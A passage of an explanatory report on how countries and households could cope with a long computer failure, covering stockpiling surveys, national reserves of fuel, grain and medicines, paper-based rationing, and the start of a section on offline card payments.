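If the taps and food shops of a city of one million people all stopped working on the same morning, residents would need 3,000 tonnes of drinking water a day, at three litres each, and 1,000 tonnes of tinned and dried food, at a kilogram each. A large lorry carries about 25 tonnes, so the city would need about 160 loads a day. Most computer failures would be milder, since the water would probably keep running.

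| Supplies for one million people | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, 3 litres a day | 9,000 tonnes, 360 loads | 21,000 tonnes, 840 loads |
| Food, 1 kg a day | 3,000 tonnes, 120 loads | 7,000 tonnes, 280 loads |
| Total | 12,000 tonnes, 480 loads | 28,000 tonnes, 1,120 loads |

Three litres leaves nothing for cooking or washing. The consumer organisation Which? cites earlier British government advice that 10 litres a day would be "most comfortable". At that rate the water alone would take 400 loads a day.

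If eight in ten residents have three days' supplies, the lorries have to serve only 200,000 people at first. That takes 32 loads a day, and drivers can go to hospitals and care homes first. On the fourth morning the need jumps to 160 loads. If the same residents have a week's supplies, the jump comes on the eighth morning. The city needs fewer deliveries in both cases, but it mainly gains time to find the lorries, drivers and diesel.

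### What people keep

Far fewer than eight in ten seem to be ready. In November 2026, three in ten Britons had an emergency stockpile, and almost a quarter had bought items for one in the past month, according to YouGov's *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile*. These stockpiles could range from a few tins and a torch to a full three days' supplies. Even if every stockpile were complete, the city in the example would still need 112 loads a day from the first morning.

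Willis (2024), in *Government wants us to prepare for emergencies with stocks of food*, quotes an older survey, without naming the pollster, in which only 15 per cent of people had an emergency supply kit. But just over 40 per cent lacked three days' non-perishable food and water, which suggests that more than half had them. Many people apparently have supplies that they don't think of as an emergency kit, so the results depend heavily on the wording. The change from 15 per cent with a "kit" to 30 per cent with a "stockpile" is therefore not good evidence of a doubling.

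Evidence that Swedes do better is mostly anecdotal. In *Action stations*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Driscoll (2026) reports that Swedes have read their brochure and that storing food there is not uncommon, but this is an impression from talking to European friends. Driscoll also asked friends whether they could manage for several days without power or shops, and almost all thought they probably could not.

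### Who can't prepare

*Children face hunger amid climate chaos* (Beament, 2026) reports a YouGov poll that asked more than 1,000 British parents of children aged 18 and under whether they could afford to follow the advice on food and water. Overall, 29 per cent expected to find it difficult, compared with 45 per cent in households with incomes under £25,000. Parents for Future, a campaign group that wants the government to do more, commissioned the poll. It leaves out pensioners and other adults without children at home, and it measures what parents think they could afford, which may differ from what they have.

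McRae (2026) objects in *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis* that the people most at risk in an emergency are the least able to prepare for one. Food banks have often helped during emergencies, but many told McRae that they were already struggling to provide food from week to week.

The Cabinet Office replies that many of the steps are free and that it worked with charities for people who use food banks or have insecure housing. The checklist suggests looking in the cupboard first and then buying an extra item or two on ordinary shopping trips. People with more than they need could give some away.

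Buying gradually helps a family that is short of money this week, but not much if it is short every week, because it will end up eating the reserve. Nearly one in ten British households faced food insecurity in 2025, according to the government assessment that Beament cites. Somebody else would have to hold the stock for them, perhaps a school or a food bank with money to buy it. In the parents' poll, 65 per cent thought the government should be most responsible for preparing for disrupted food or water supplies, and 28 per cent chose individuals or families.

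Storage can also be a problem. A family of four needs 36 litres of drinking water for three days, or 84 litres, weighing 84 kilograms, for a week. That fits easily in a garage, but a family living in one rented room may have nowhere to put it. The checklist acknowledges that not everyone can do everything and tells people to take the steps that work for them, but a family without storage space would still have no water in reserve.

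People who depend on prescription medicines face a further difficulty because they can't buy extra tablets with their shopping. The British checklist advises requesting a repeat prescription up to five working days before the patient needs it. If the pharmacy takes all five days, the new box arrives just as the old one runs out, and a computer failure that morning would leave the patient without medicine. To keep a three-day reserve, the patient would have to order three days earlier, and the doctor's practice would have to allow it.

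The government also encourages people who may need extra help to join the free Priority Services Register, which electricity, gas and water companies use to identify them. Many households qualify, including those with children under five. In a computer failure, the companies could use the register only if they had a recent copy they could still read, ideally on paper.

### What happened after 22 October

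In the ten days from the campaign's launch, sales of hand sanitiser were 83 per cent higher than in the same days of 2025, bottled water 67 per cent higher and tinned and jarred goods 37 per cent higher, according to figures from the market researcher Worldpanel in EconoTimes' *UK Shoppers Buy More Emergency Supplies After Readiness Campaign* (2026). About 400,000 more people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical pack stayed at around 500 grams. Worldpanel's Fraser McKevitt interpreted this as measured preparation rather than panic buying, which seems right, since people who panic usually buy more at once. Fewer than a third of households bought any bottled water in October.

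People also took out more cash. Britons held up to £700 million in extra cash after five weeks, according to Bank of England data cited in *British households are hoarding emergency supplies and more than $900 million* (Ma, *Fortune*, 2026). Withdrawals ran at about double the pace of the previous three years. The £700 million is only about £10 per person, less than the roughly $36 per person that Americans withdrew before the year 2000. This average doesn't show how many people withdrew extra cash, but if each of them took £100, £700 million would mean seven million people.

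It is harder to tell how much of this the campaign caused. Cyberattacks hit hundreds of organisations in the same weeks, including attacks that warmed refrigerators in French supermarkets, and the Bank of England did not single out a reason for the rise in cash. Ma also treats October's retail figures as a sign of stockpiling, but clothing sales grew faster than food sales, and the campaign began only nine days before the month ended. The best evidence for an effect comes from the supermarkets, which told the Office for National Statistics that "Be Ready" had boosted sales of tinned food and long-life milk.

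Much of the advice had been on a government website since May 2024. The changes in October were mainly the publicity and the news, so one or both probably moved people who had ignored the website. It is unclear whether the effect will last. Driscoll bought batteries, candles, a camping light and a power pack when Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022, but lost interest before buying the tinned food. The checklist asks people to go through their supplies every six months, and nobody will know until the spring how many did.

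### Alert but not alarmed

PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reports that some critics thought the publicity was too weak. Driscoll points out that Sweden had issued its brochure almost two years earlier, and thinks British ministers hold back because they fear seeming bossy or setting off panic buying. The Cabinet Office says the campaign will build over three years. More than 500 organisations have agreed to spread the message, and radio and social media advertisements will follow.

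Unlike these channels, a printed brochure is still readable when the internet is down. The British checklist is available to download, but people have to print it before they need it.

Ministers have also been inconsistent about what people should prepare for. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions storms and wildfires but neither cyberattacks nor war, while the campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, mentions cyberattacks. On launch day the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, asked how people would cope if "the payment systems at the local supermarket went down", and later said the government wanted them "alert but not alarmed", according to Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026). An opinion article, PoliticsHome's *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026), argues that half-truths could do more damage than good. Being frank also has a practical benefit, because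 someone who expects a storm will buy a torch but may not think of cash.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *‘Be Ready’ won’t keep us safe. We need to ‘Protest and Survive’* (2026) objects to the whole exercise and likens the advice to "Protect and Survive", the government's 1980s guidance on nuclear attack. The comparison is fair if ministers present nine litres of water as protection against war, but much less fair for a three-day outage, when a person would drink about that much.

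### Buying after the warning

Even this calm burst of shopping had some effect on stock. Focal Systems, a company that tracks what shops have in stock, recorded three times as many gaps among long-life milk products on 28 October as on the day before the launch, according to EconoTimes. Gaps for bottled water nearly doubled compared with the previous four weeks, while tinned food looked normal for the season. The company said storms may have contributed. Ordering systems and lorries were still working, so shops could restock.

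If half the residents of the city of one million buy nine litres of water each, they will need 4.5 million litres. Spread over six months, that is about one extra lorry load a day, which shops could easily supply. If everyone buys on the afternoon of a warning, it is 180 loads in one day, and most of those people will go home without water. The first to arrive will tend to be people with cars, free time and savings.

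Advice to stock up is therefore most useful long before supplies seem necessary, when people are least inclined to listen. Where few households have supplies, an official who learns of a likely attack has a reason to keep quiet, because a warning could lead people to empty the shops before the attack happens.

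## How long would stocks of fuel, food and medicine last, and can they be released without computers?

Once households use up what they keep at home, they depend on shops, which may in turn depend on national reserves. Finland has enough grain for nine months and enough fuel for at least five, according to *National Emergency Supply Agency* (2026), an assessment by the Finnish agency of the same name (NESA). Before people can use such reserves, someone with authority has to release them. Workers then have to find the stock, process any raw grain or crude oil, and transport and distribute the products. Computers normally help with every step.

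### Ninety days of what?

The best-known stock rule comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 countries that respond jointly to oil shortages. Members must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports (imports minus exports), as the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* explains. The rule therefore shows how long a country could replace foreign oil, not how long it could live on the reserve alone.

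The European Union adds a consumption test, requiring member states to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater, according to the IEA's *Finland's legislation on oil security*. For example, a country that uses 100,000 barrels a day and imports 25,000 of them would need 2.25 million barrels to cover 90 days of imports, which would last 22.5 days if all other supplies stopped. The consumption test raises the requirement to 6.1 million barrels.

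The United States exports more petroleum than it imports, so the 90-day rule no longer requires it to hold any stocks (GAO, *Energy Security*, 2026). It still has the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which fell to 270 million barrels in late November 2026, its lowest level since 1982 (Jeles, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*, 2026). Americans use roughly 20 million barrels of petroleum a day, so the reserve holds about two weeks' consumption.

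The US oil reserve holds about two weeks of national consumption, but the pumps could not deliver it that quickly. Business Report's *America’s oil backstop is showing its age* puts the maximum withdrawal rate at about 2.7 million barrels a day, down from 4.4 million. At that rate the oil would last 100 days and cover about 13 per cent of what the country uses.

### Who holds what

The US government owns its oil reserve. Sweden and Switzerland require oil companies to hold minimum stocks, and Finland combines company stocks with those of a state agency. Company stocks have a practical advantage in an emergency because the government can release them by lowering the required minimum, and the fuel may already be in the company's own depot.

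Finnish oil importers must hold stocks equal to two months of the previous year's average net imports, and state stocks bring the total to at least five months. The government's 2024 decision on security of supply goals (*Valtioneuvoston päätös huoltovarmuuden tavoitteista*) bases the five months on expected energy needs in a crisis, including the military's. Those needs could differ from normal use, since people may drive less and the army more. Importers may keep up to 30 per cent of their compulsory stocks abroad.

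Swiss companies have long had to hold enough petrol, diesel and heating oil to cover about four and a half months of normal consumption, and enough staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil to cover three to four months. Sweden sold most of its Cold War food stocks but decided in 2025 to build new ones, starting with grain in the north.

| Stock | Size or legal minimum | Measured against | Form | Holder |
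|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU oil | 90 or 61 days, whichever gives more | Net imports or consumption | At least a third refined | States or companies |
| Finnish fuel | At least five months | Expected need in a crisis | Crude and refined | State agency and importers |
| Finnish grain | Nine months (minimum six) | Normal human consumption | Unmilled | State agency |
| Finnish medicines | Up to ten months | Average use in the previous year | Mostly finished | Companies and hospitals |
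| Swedish oil | The EU minimum | Net imports or consumption | At least a third refined | Companies |
| Swedish food | New reserve, still being built | Not yet comparable | Grain first | State |
| Swiss fuel | About four and a half months | Normal consumption | Refined | Companies |
| Swiss staple foods | Three to four months | Normal consumption | Grain and finished goods | Companies |
| US oil | 270 million barrels | No current target | Crude only | Federal government |

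The EU requires minimum stocks of oil but not of food, and the United States has no general food reserve for its own population. The American medical stockpile is mainly for epidemics and attacks, and would not replace ordinary prescriptions for long. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to store a six-month supply of the active ingredients for about 26 critical drugs. Factories would still have to turn these ingredients into tablets.

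### From a salt cavern to a filling station

The American oil reserve is stored in 60 salt caverns thousands of feet underground in Texas and Louisiana. After the president orders a release, workers pump river or lake water into the bottom of a cavern, which pushes the crude up through a well. Commercial pipelines or ships take the crude to refineries, which turn it into petrol and diesel. Other companies then move the fuel to distribution centres and filling stations.

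GAO reports that the reserve must be ready to start releasing oil within 13 days' notice, nearly twice as long as the week that Sweden asks households to manage alone. On 11 March 2026, after war in the Middle East cut off oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, IEA members agreed on the largest release in the agency's history. Stocks in Europe and the Americas were to become available only from the end of the month, according to the IEA (2026). Physical limits at storage sites then limited US releases to about 9 million barrels a week, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US emergency stockpile dropping to critical levels, DOE continues to release crude*. That is less than half the maximum rate given by Business Report.

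So the country has shown that it can draw large amounts of oil from its caverns. It also released 180 million barrels in 2022, although the Energy Department has never formally evaluated what could be learned from that release. But pipelines, refineries and banks were working both times. The reserve relies on electrical and cybersecurity systems, and nobody has shown publicly how much oil it could deliver if attackers disabled its controls.

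The weak point may also be further along the supply chain. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries refined fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States, shut down for several days after ransomware hit its business computers. Filling stations ran out of fuel while the national reserve held more than 600 million barrels of crude oil. Releasing more crude would not have helped, because the refineries already had fuel that they couldn't send.

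Finland has a single refinery, at Porvoo (NESA, 2026). It can make far more fuel than the country needs, so it could lose part of its output without causing a shortage. If an attack stopped it completely, Finland's crude would be of little use until engineers repaired the controls or a ship took the oil to a foreign refinery. The country's stocks of finished diesel would still be usable if depot staff could load tankers by hand.

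A release is also usually a sale or a loan. When Finland put 369,000 barrels of crude on the market during the war in Ukraine, it planned to charge the market price, according to High North News' *Finland Releases 369,000 Barrels of Crude Oil to the Market*. A seller needs a buyer, a contract and a way to receive the money, unless officials have agreed in advance to deliver the oil first and settle payment later. The decision to release oil can also depend on computers. The IEA tests its members' emergency communications and data collection with an exercise run entirely by email.

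### From a silo to a loaf

Finland stores grain rather than finished food because its Government decided that storing enough finished food to feed the country was unrealistic, given its volume, storage conditions and shelf life. The country therefore counts on the food industry to keep working. Once officials release wheat, a lorry takes it to a mill, which cleans, dampens and grinds it. Another lorry takes the flour to a bakery, and a third takes the bread to shops.

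A modern mill needs electricity and usually automatic controls. A bakery also needs yeast, salt and packaging, and NESA warned in April 2026 that disruptions to plastic raw materials could affect food supplies within months. Lorries need bookings, drivers and diesel.

Suppose a city normally eats 180 tonnes of bread a day. During a computer failure, its silos can release enough grain for 200 tonnes, its bakeries can bake 150 and its lorries can deliver 120. But the mills, working by hand, can grind flour for only 60. The city then gets 60 tonnes, because

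daily supply = the capacity of the slowest step

At this rate, nine months' grain would last 27 months. The reserve has tripled by the usual measure, days of cover, but only because people are getting a third of their normal bread. More grain would not increase the bread supply, but a second mill that staff could run by hand might double it.

A stock measured in months therefore provides months of supply only if every later step can keep up. It can last longer if people need less or if farms and imports keep adding to it. Finland normally grows all its own food grain, so its nine-month stock could cover a partial shortfall after a bad harvest for a long time. That is a good reason to hold the grain, but it is little guide to how Finland would manage a fortnight without mill controls. NESA's assessment gives the size of the stock but doesn't estimate how much flour the mills could produce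 by hand.

Finland also spreads its reserves over many warehouses in secret locations, Nordic Labour Journal reports. A fire or a blocked road at one site would leave the others usable. But because the public does not know where the warehouses are, staff need a reliable list of sites, quantities and contacts. *Security of supply and resilience in a changing security environment* (Hagelstam, 2025) lists databases of critical resources and a high-security data centre among NESA's services for severe situations. Both should make the information harder to lose, but staff would still need a copy they could read without a network.

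A paper inventory would work well for grain, since a silo can stand untouched for months and last month's printout may still be right. In a busy medicine warehouse, the printout could be wrong within hours, so staff would need a new one every night and a paper record of everything that left the building after it was printed.

### From a medicine warehouse to a patient

Finland requires manufacturers, importers, hospitals and its public health institute to keep reserves of medicines. The requirement covers 1,350 products, according to the Finnish Government's proposal to amend the law. Importers must hold ten months' average consumption of antimicrobials, which include antibiotics.

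Finland's medicine reserves are often smaller than the law requires. In 2025 the Finnish Medicines Agency granted 406 permits to go below the minimum, almost all because of temporary shortages. In most years from 2021 to 2025 the most common shortfall was between 21 and 50 per cent, but in 2024 most permits allowed 81 to 100 per cent. Some permits extended earlier ones, so 406 is not the number of medicines that fell short. The permits are also evidence that the reserves work, since companies draw on them when deliveries are late. But a cyberattack could come when companies had already used part of the stock.

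Suppose an importer runs short of an antibiotic because a foreign factory has lost its computers. The importer applies to the medicines agency, which decides how much the importer may take from its reserve and when it must replace it. A wholesaler sends the packs to pharmacies, where a pharmacist checks each prescription and takes payment. In a widespread shortage, the health ministry can lower the required stocks. It may also release the state's own medicines for domestic treatment when commercial and compulsory stocks are insufficient, so officials need to know what companies have left, and most of that information is in the companies' inventory software.

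Importers also need permission before they draw on the reserve. The agency rejected six applications in 2025 because companies had applied after drawing on it. An importer that couldn't reach the agency during an outage would have good reason not to release its packs. Hospitals may already use their reserves without permission if a supply disruption makes this necessary. The proposal would give companies more freedom to reduce their stocks on their own initiative from January 2027. The government wants to cut paperwork, but the change would also help in a computer failure.

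Finnish doctors normally prescribe through a national database, but during a technical fault they may legally write a paper prescription or telephone the pharmacy. The pharmacist might then be unable to see how many repeats remained or which other medicines the patient took, and would have to rely on the patient, an old label or a call to the doctor. Insulin and many vaccines need refrigeration. After attacks like those on French supermarkets, pharmacy staff would have to check temperatures with a separate thermometer and be able to switch the refrigerators to local control.

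### Shops that stay open

NESA is building a crisis retail network called TOIMIVA. The agency plans to equip about 300 grocery shops and 120 filling stations with backup power and other means of staying open, according to its *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues* (2025). That is roughly one shop per 19,000 Finns and one station per 47,000.

In January 2024 NESA expected nobody to be more than 50 kilometres from a working shop and filling station in cities, or 150 kilometres in the countryside (NESA, *World Economic Forum*, 2024). By November 2025 the distance for fuel had risen to 150 to 250 kilometres. A car that burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres would use 35 litres, most of a tank, on a round trip to a station 250 kilometres away.

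Most of the network is still a plan. By April 2026 NESA had chosen sites and equipment suppliers for a pilot in one region, Kymenlaakso, and was looking for a contractor to study the national version, according to NESA's *Toteutettavuustutkimus* (2026). The 2024 announcement mentioned a network covering 95 per cent of the population by 2029, but the later one said the network would be built "in the coming years", as NESA's funding allowed.

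Generators mainly help with power cuts. A shop with a generator but no way to order food can sell only what it already has in stock. NESA said in 2024 that payments, data links, central warehouses, deliveries and fuel for the generators needed further work. In April 2026 it still listed the reliability of grocery shops among the parts of the food supply that needed improvement.

### Finished goods near the people who need them

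Storing ready-to-use goods close to the people who will use them can avoid most of these bottlenecks. Diesel in a local tank can be used without a refinery, and tablets in a hospital cupboard without a factory or long-distance lorry. The IEA recommends holding some oil as refined products for this reason, even in countries with large refineries. In March 2026 its members planned to contribute 426 million barrels, of which 301 million were crude (IEA, 2026). The American share was all crude, while Sweden's 2.1 million barrels were all refined products from company stocks and could have gone to customers even if every refinery had been shut.

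Finished goods cost more to store and often spoil sooner. Companies deal with this by rotating stock, selling the oldest first and replacing it with new. Suppose an importer holds ten months' sales of an antibiotic that arrives with 18 months until it expires. Each pack spends about ten months in the warehouse and reaches the pharmacy with eight months left. If sales fall by half, the same stock takes 20 months to sell, and some of it expires unsold.

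The Finnish Government wants to moderately reduce the ten-month requirement for antimicrobials because companies may struggle to rotate so much stock. It also wants a lower minimum for HIV medicines, which would be expensive to store for ten months. Companies receive an annual payment based on the money tied up in their reserves. For most medicines, the rate is the Bank of Finland's reference rate plus two percentage points, so a company with €1 million of stock would receive €45,000 a year if the reference rate were 2.5 per cent. Payments to companies rose from about €2.0 million in 2021 to €5.4 million in 2025.

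It would be cheaper to store just enough finished or half-finished goods to last through repairs. If the mills in the bread example needed three weeks to restore their controls, the bakeries would need about 2,700 tonnes of flour, or about 110 lorry loads, to keep making their usual 180 tonnes of bread a day. White flour keeps for months, so bakers could use the oldest sacks first and waste very little.

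## How can fuel and food be shared out on paper?

When shops have less bread or petrol than people want, the first people in the queue can take most of it. During the Second World War, many governments prevented this by issuing coupons. Each coupon let its holder buy a fixed amount, and the buyer still paid in money.

### Coupons as a second currency

The Office of Price Administration's *Rationing in World War II* (1946) describes how this American federal agency ran four kinds of rationing:

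- **Uniform coupons** gave everyone the same amount of one product, such as sugar.
- **Points** let people choose within a group of products, such as meat, fats and cheese.
- **Differential coupons** gave people different amounts of petrol or heating oil according to need.
- **Certificates** let an applicant who had proved a need buy one item, such as a tyre or a stove.

Schoolteachers registered much of the population and handed out books of ration stamps. They and other registrars issued 123 million copies of the first book between 4 and 7 May 1942, according to the University of Delaware. For petrol, the letter on a driver's stamp had to match a sticker on the windscreen. The basic "A" stamp allowed a driver three to five gallons a week, according to NCpedia's *Gasoline coupons*.

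The coupons then had to travel back up the supply chain. Suppose a grocer starts with 100 kilograms of sugar and sells 60. The grocer should now have 40 kilograms on the shelf and coupons for 60. The wholesaler delivers another 60 kilograms only in exchange for those coupons, and uses them to buy from the refinery, which surrenders them to the government. Between deliveries,

stock + coupons held = opening stock

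An inspector can therefore weigh the stock and find that ten kilograms are unaccounted for, without seeing any sales records.

Large shops soon had more stamps than they could count, so they deposited them in ration accounts at ordinary banks and gave their suppliers cheques made out in pounds of sugar or pairs of shoes. At first the banks destroyed the stamps, but forgery became so common that the agency had them sent to eight regional centres for inspection. It printed the stamps on special paper with ink that showed only under ultraviolet light.

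In June 1945 the system had more than 5,600 local boards, over 100,000 volunteers and about 27,000 paid staff, for a population of roughly 130 million. At the same ratio, a region of one million people would need about 43 boards and nearly 1,000 volunteers and staff, plus shop assistants and bank clerks to handle the coupons.

### The 4.8 billion coupons nobody used

After the oil shortage of 1973–74, the US government spent over $10 million printing 4.8 billion petrol coupons. *Viewpoint*, a column in *Reason* by the economist Murray Rothbard, reports that about nine years later 2,000 tons of them were still in an army depot at Pueblo, Colorado. The paper had decayed, the metal straps had broken and several million coupons were missing. Officials had to keep guarding the coupons because change machines would accept them, as their portrait of George Washington was so similar to the one on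 the dollar bill. Rothbard opposed rationing and mixed up the wartime petrol classes, so the column's details may be unreliable.

By then the government had a new plan. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan* (1980) was meant for a shortfall of about 20 per cent or more that lasted at least 30 days. For each ration period, officials would:

1. estimate how much petrol would be available and create rights to buy that amount;
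2. set aside rights for national emergencies, farms, other priority users, businesses and local hardship cases;
3. post the remaining rights, as ration cheques, to the owners of registered vehicles.

Owners would exchange the cheques for coupons at banks and other approved places. Filling stations would pass used coupons to their suppliers to get more petrol, much as grocers had done with sugar.

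The planners had to choose between giving rations to vehicles and giving them to licensed drivers. GAO noted in 1978 that officials had studied this question in 1974, 1975 and 1976. The U.S. Department of Energy chose vehicles because the number of cars in a household was the best guide to how far it drove. The department's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980) estimated that the poorest households would earn an average of $163 a year by selling coupons they didn't need. Giving rations to drivers would have earned them $460, but at a higher cost to middle-income households.

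The department warned that in the first three months, up to 15 million people might not receive rations they were entitled to, and up to 10 million might receive rations they were not entitled to. Preparing the system would cost $103 million, starting it $464 million and running it $474 million a quarter. Preparation would take at least 12 months, and the department hoped to start rationing within 90 days of a decision to do so. It thought rationing was justified only if there was a severe shortage and nobody could find a better alternative.

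The United States never used the plan. In September 1981 GAO found the government "almost totally unprepared" for disruptions to oil imports, according to LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject*. The plan would have been a poor fallback for a computer failure because, although drivers would have used paper coupons, the government would have used computers and a national file of vehicle registrations to decide who got them.

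### A card with numbered squares

*Rationing in a National Security Emergency* (1984), the Center for Planning and Research's guidance for the US emergency management agency, describes a much simpler system. It was meant for areas that had survived a nuclear attack but might have lost data processing and telecommunications.

The head of each household would fill in a paper form listing its members. Every person would then receive a food card with a column for each kind of food and a row for each week. When a shopper bought eggs, the cashier would punch out that week's egg square. The suggested weekly ration included six eggs, seven pints of milk and three pounds of boneless meat. People who ate lunch in restaurants would receive a separate meal card and lose some squares from their food card.

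Petrol cards would also have numbered squares, but the local board would announce later how much petrol each square was worth. If a tanker failed to arrive, the board could lower the amount without printing new cards. The guidance recommends choosing registration clerks who know the people in their area, which would help them spot false claims without a database.

Shops could run a punched-card system by hand, but a punched card does not give the shop a coupon to send to its supplier, so the board would have to control deliveries by counting stock. Someone who registered in two districts could also get two cards unless the boards compared their lists.

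### Who comes first

A rationing plan must also provide for users such as ambulances, food lorries and hospital generators, which need more fuel than a household ration would give them. The 1980 plan gave extra petrol to emergency services, public transport, farms, energy producers, post and parcel firms, and newspaper distributors. Farms, taxis and rental cars had been added since the previous year's version, which left less for everyone else.

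The department left diesel out of the plan because diesel and heating oil are so similar that people could easily use one in place of the other, and because it expected enforcement to cost too much. This is a serious gap because most food lorries run on diesel. Depots would probably have to control diesel by deciding which bulk customers to supply first.

The US Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, provides for priority allocation like that in the Cold War plans. Suppliers must fill orders with a government rating first. There are two ratings, and DX orders come before DO orders. Suppliers fill orders with the same rating by the date the customer needs delivery. Congress has to renew the act's main powers every few years.

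Suppose a depot has 30,000 litres of diesel left, and a haulier and a food wholesaler have each ordered 20,000. If the wholesaler's order has a priority rating under the US Defense Production Act, it gets all 20,000 litres and the haulier gets the remaining 10,000. The order can be a signed sheet of paper, so the method would work without a network. A supplier can also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. But if officials rate every order, the ratings no longer help the depot to choose. The act does not let the president ration petrol among classes of users without Congress's approval.

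Britain's National Emergency Plan for Fuel controls supply at filling stations and depots instead of using coupons. Under the Energy Act 1976, ministers can reserve certain filling stations for emergency services and other critical users, limit how much other drivers buy on each visit, and direct bulk deliveries. Staff at a reserved station need to recognise a priority user, perhaps from a uniform, a marked vehicle or a letter, but they don't need a national register.

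### Did anyone ration fuel in 2026?

The war in the Middle East gave several governments a reason to ration fuel in 2026, most clearly Iran's. In August a US blockade and attacks on refineries left the country short of 15 million litres of petrol a day (*Long queues form at petrol stations in Iran*, The Irish Times, 2026). In September the government doubled the price heavy users paid for their top tier of petrol (Vujanovic, *Petrol prices to double under Iran's war economy*, 2026).

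To charge heavy users more, a station has to know how much fuel each driver has already bought. Iran has long tracked this with an electronic fuel card system, which attackers disabled in 2021. It is unclear whether stations had a paper version ready in 2026.

Pakistan cut the fuel allowance for official vehicles in September, according to Al-Monitor's *Pakistan announces austerity measures to conserve fuel as Gulf conflict spirals* (2026). A government can do this with a memo because it is limiting its own purchases. In Britain, LADbible's *Government confirms who gets first priority on fuel* (2026) reported proposals for rationing and a 50 mph speed limit. A day later, with diesel at a record price, LADbible's *Donald Trump threat risks fuel rationing* (2026) described the list of who would get fuel first as a plan for a possible shortage. None of these measures tested whether a government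 could ration fuel to the public on paper.

### A region with 40 per cent of its fuel

Suppose a region of one million people has 500,000 private vehicles and normally uses 15 million litres of road fuel a week. A cyberattack on its depots cuts deliveries to 40 per cent of that, or 6 million litres. For simplicity, petrol and diesel count as one fuel here.

Officials reserve 1 million litres for emergency services, hospitals and utilities, and 2 million for farms and food transport. They also keep 300,000 litres for hardship cases, which is 5 per cent of the total, the minimum share that the 1980 plan gave to state reserves. That leaves 2.7 million litres for private vehicles:

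weekly ration = 2,700,000 ÷ 500,000 = 5.4 litres

A car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres could drive about 77 kilometres a week. This assumes that the vehicle register is accurate, and the table shows what happens if it isn't.

| Vehicle register | Divide 2.7 million litres by | Weekly ration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 500,000 vehicles | 5.4 litres | The ration matches the supply |
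| 50,000 vehicles missing | 450,000 vehicles | 6.0 litres | The missing owners claim another 300,000 litres |
| 50,000 false entries | 550,000 vehicles | 4.9 litres | About 245,000 litres may go to people with no right to them |
| No register | 1,000,000 people | 2.7 litres each | A family of four with one car gets 10.8 litres, and a driver living alone gets 2.7 |

If 50,000 vehicles are missing from the register, their owners' claims use up the entire hardship reserve in the first week. False entries are harder to notice because nobody complains about receiving too much. Officials could detect 50,000 extra vehicles by comparing the register with a total printed before the attack, but this would not reveal whether an intruder had replaced 50,000 real owners with false ones.

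Without a register, officials could ask drivers to bring their vehicle and its papers to a local board, which would stamp the papers so that nobody could use them twice. Officials would not know the number of vehicles in advance, so they should start with a low ration and raise it once they had counted the claims.

### Coupons, queues, limits or prices

| Method | Speed | Fairness | Fraud | Data needed |
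|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons or cards | Days to many months | Similar shares, with extra for proven need | Forgery, theft, double registration | A register, or applications in person |
| Queues | Immediate | Favour people with free time | Bribes and queue-jumping | None |
| Purchase limits | Same day | Spread fuel more widely, but reward repeat visits | Visiting several stations | None, unless stations share records |
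| Higher prices | Immediate | Favour people with money | Illegal sales if officials cap the price | The price and a way to pay |

A purchase limit would not be enough in the example. If each driver could buy 15 litres per visit, the 2.7 million litres would supply only 180,000 of the 500,000 vehicles. The rest would find the pumps empty, and many would queue earlier the next week.

Rothbard opposed rationing, arguing that price controls cause shortages in the first place. People would drive less if prices rose, and the U.S. Department of Energy accepted that coupons would be worthless if the price rose far enough to end the shortage. But it estimated that letting the price rise that far in a 20 per cent shortfall would transfer about $160 billion a year from consumers to suppliers. In a computer failure, higher prices also might not bring in much more fuel, because the depots would have fuel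 they couldn't load. Tradeable coupons still give people a reason to save petrol, and the money from selling them goes to drivers who use less than their share.

### How soon could a country start?

The fastest American precedent is from 1942. The government started rationing tyres in January, weeks after the country entered the war, and sugar in May, about five months after entry. It set up local boards very quickly to ration tyres, and could rely on working telephones and banks and on offices full of clerks who were used to paper records.

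The 1984 guidance is much more optimistic. Like the earlier Cold War plans, it relies on a five-day ban on sales to give officials time to prepare the cards. Five days might be enough in the region above if everything were ready. Registering 500,000 vehicle owners at five minutes each would take about 42,000 hours, so 1,000 clerks working eight hours a day would need just over five days. If each sheet held four cards, a press printing 5,000 sheets an hour could produce them in 25 hours.

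Even a simple local ration card would probably take several weeks to introduce if a country first had to design the form, choose the rules and find the clerks. A national coupon system with secure printing and ration accounts could take more than a year, judging by the 1980 plan. The government could start reserving filling stations for priority users and limiting purchases on the first day if officials already had the authority and station staff had written instructions.

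Storing forms, paper and printing plates in each district would make more sense than storing finished coupons. The coupons at Pueblo were worth stealing even before rationing began, but a blank card is worth little until a local board stamps it.

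## How can people pay when networks are down?

In the Nordic countries, most people pay in shops by card or phone, which normally requires a live connection to the customer's bank. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have prepared ways for shops to take card payments for about a week without that connection.

### A card purchase with and without a connection

A card payment usually involves a customer, a shop, the shop's payment company (the acquirer) and the customer's bank (the issuer), as the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains. The shop's terminal sends a request through the acquirer and a card network, such as Visa, to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is not blocked and that the account has enough money, then approves or refuses the purchase. Later the acquirer pays the shop, and the issuer takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer.

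A fault anywhere along this route can stop the request. The shop and the bank may both be working while a company between them is down, according to *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), a report from Finance Finland, the Finnish financial industry's trade body.

If the request can't get through, the chip on a physical card can approve the purchase instead of the bank. Most bank cards follow a technical standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. An offline purchase works roughly like this:

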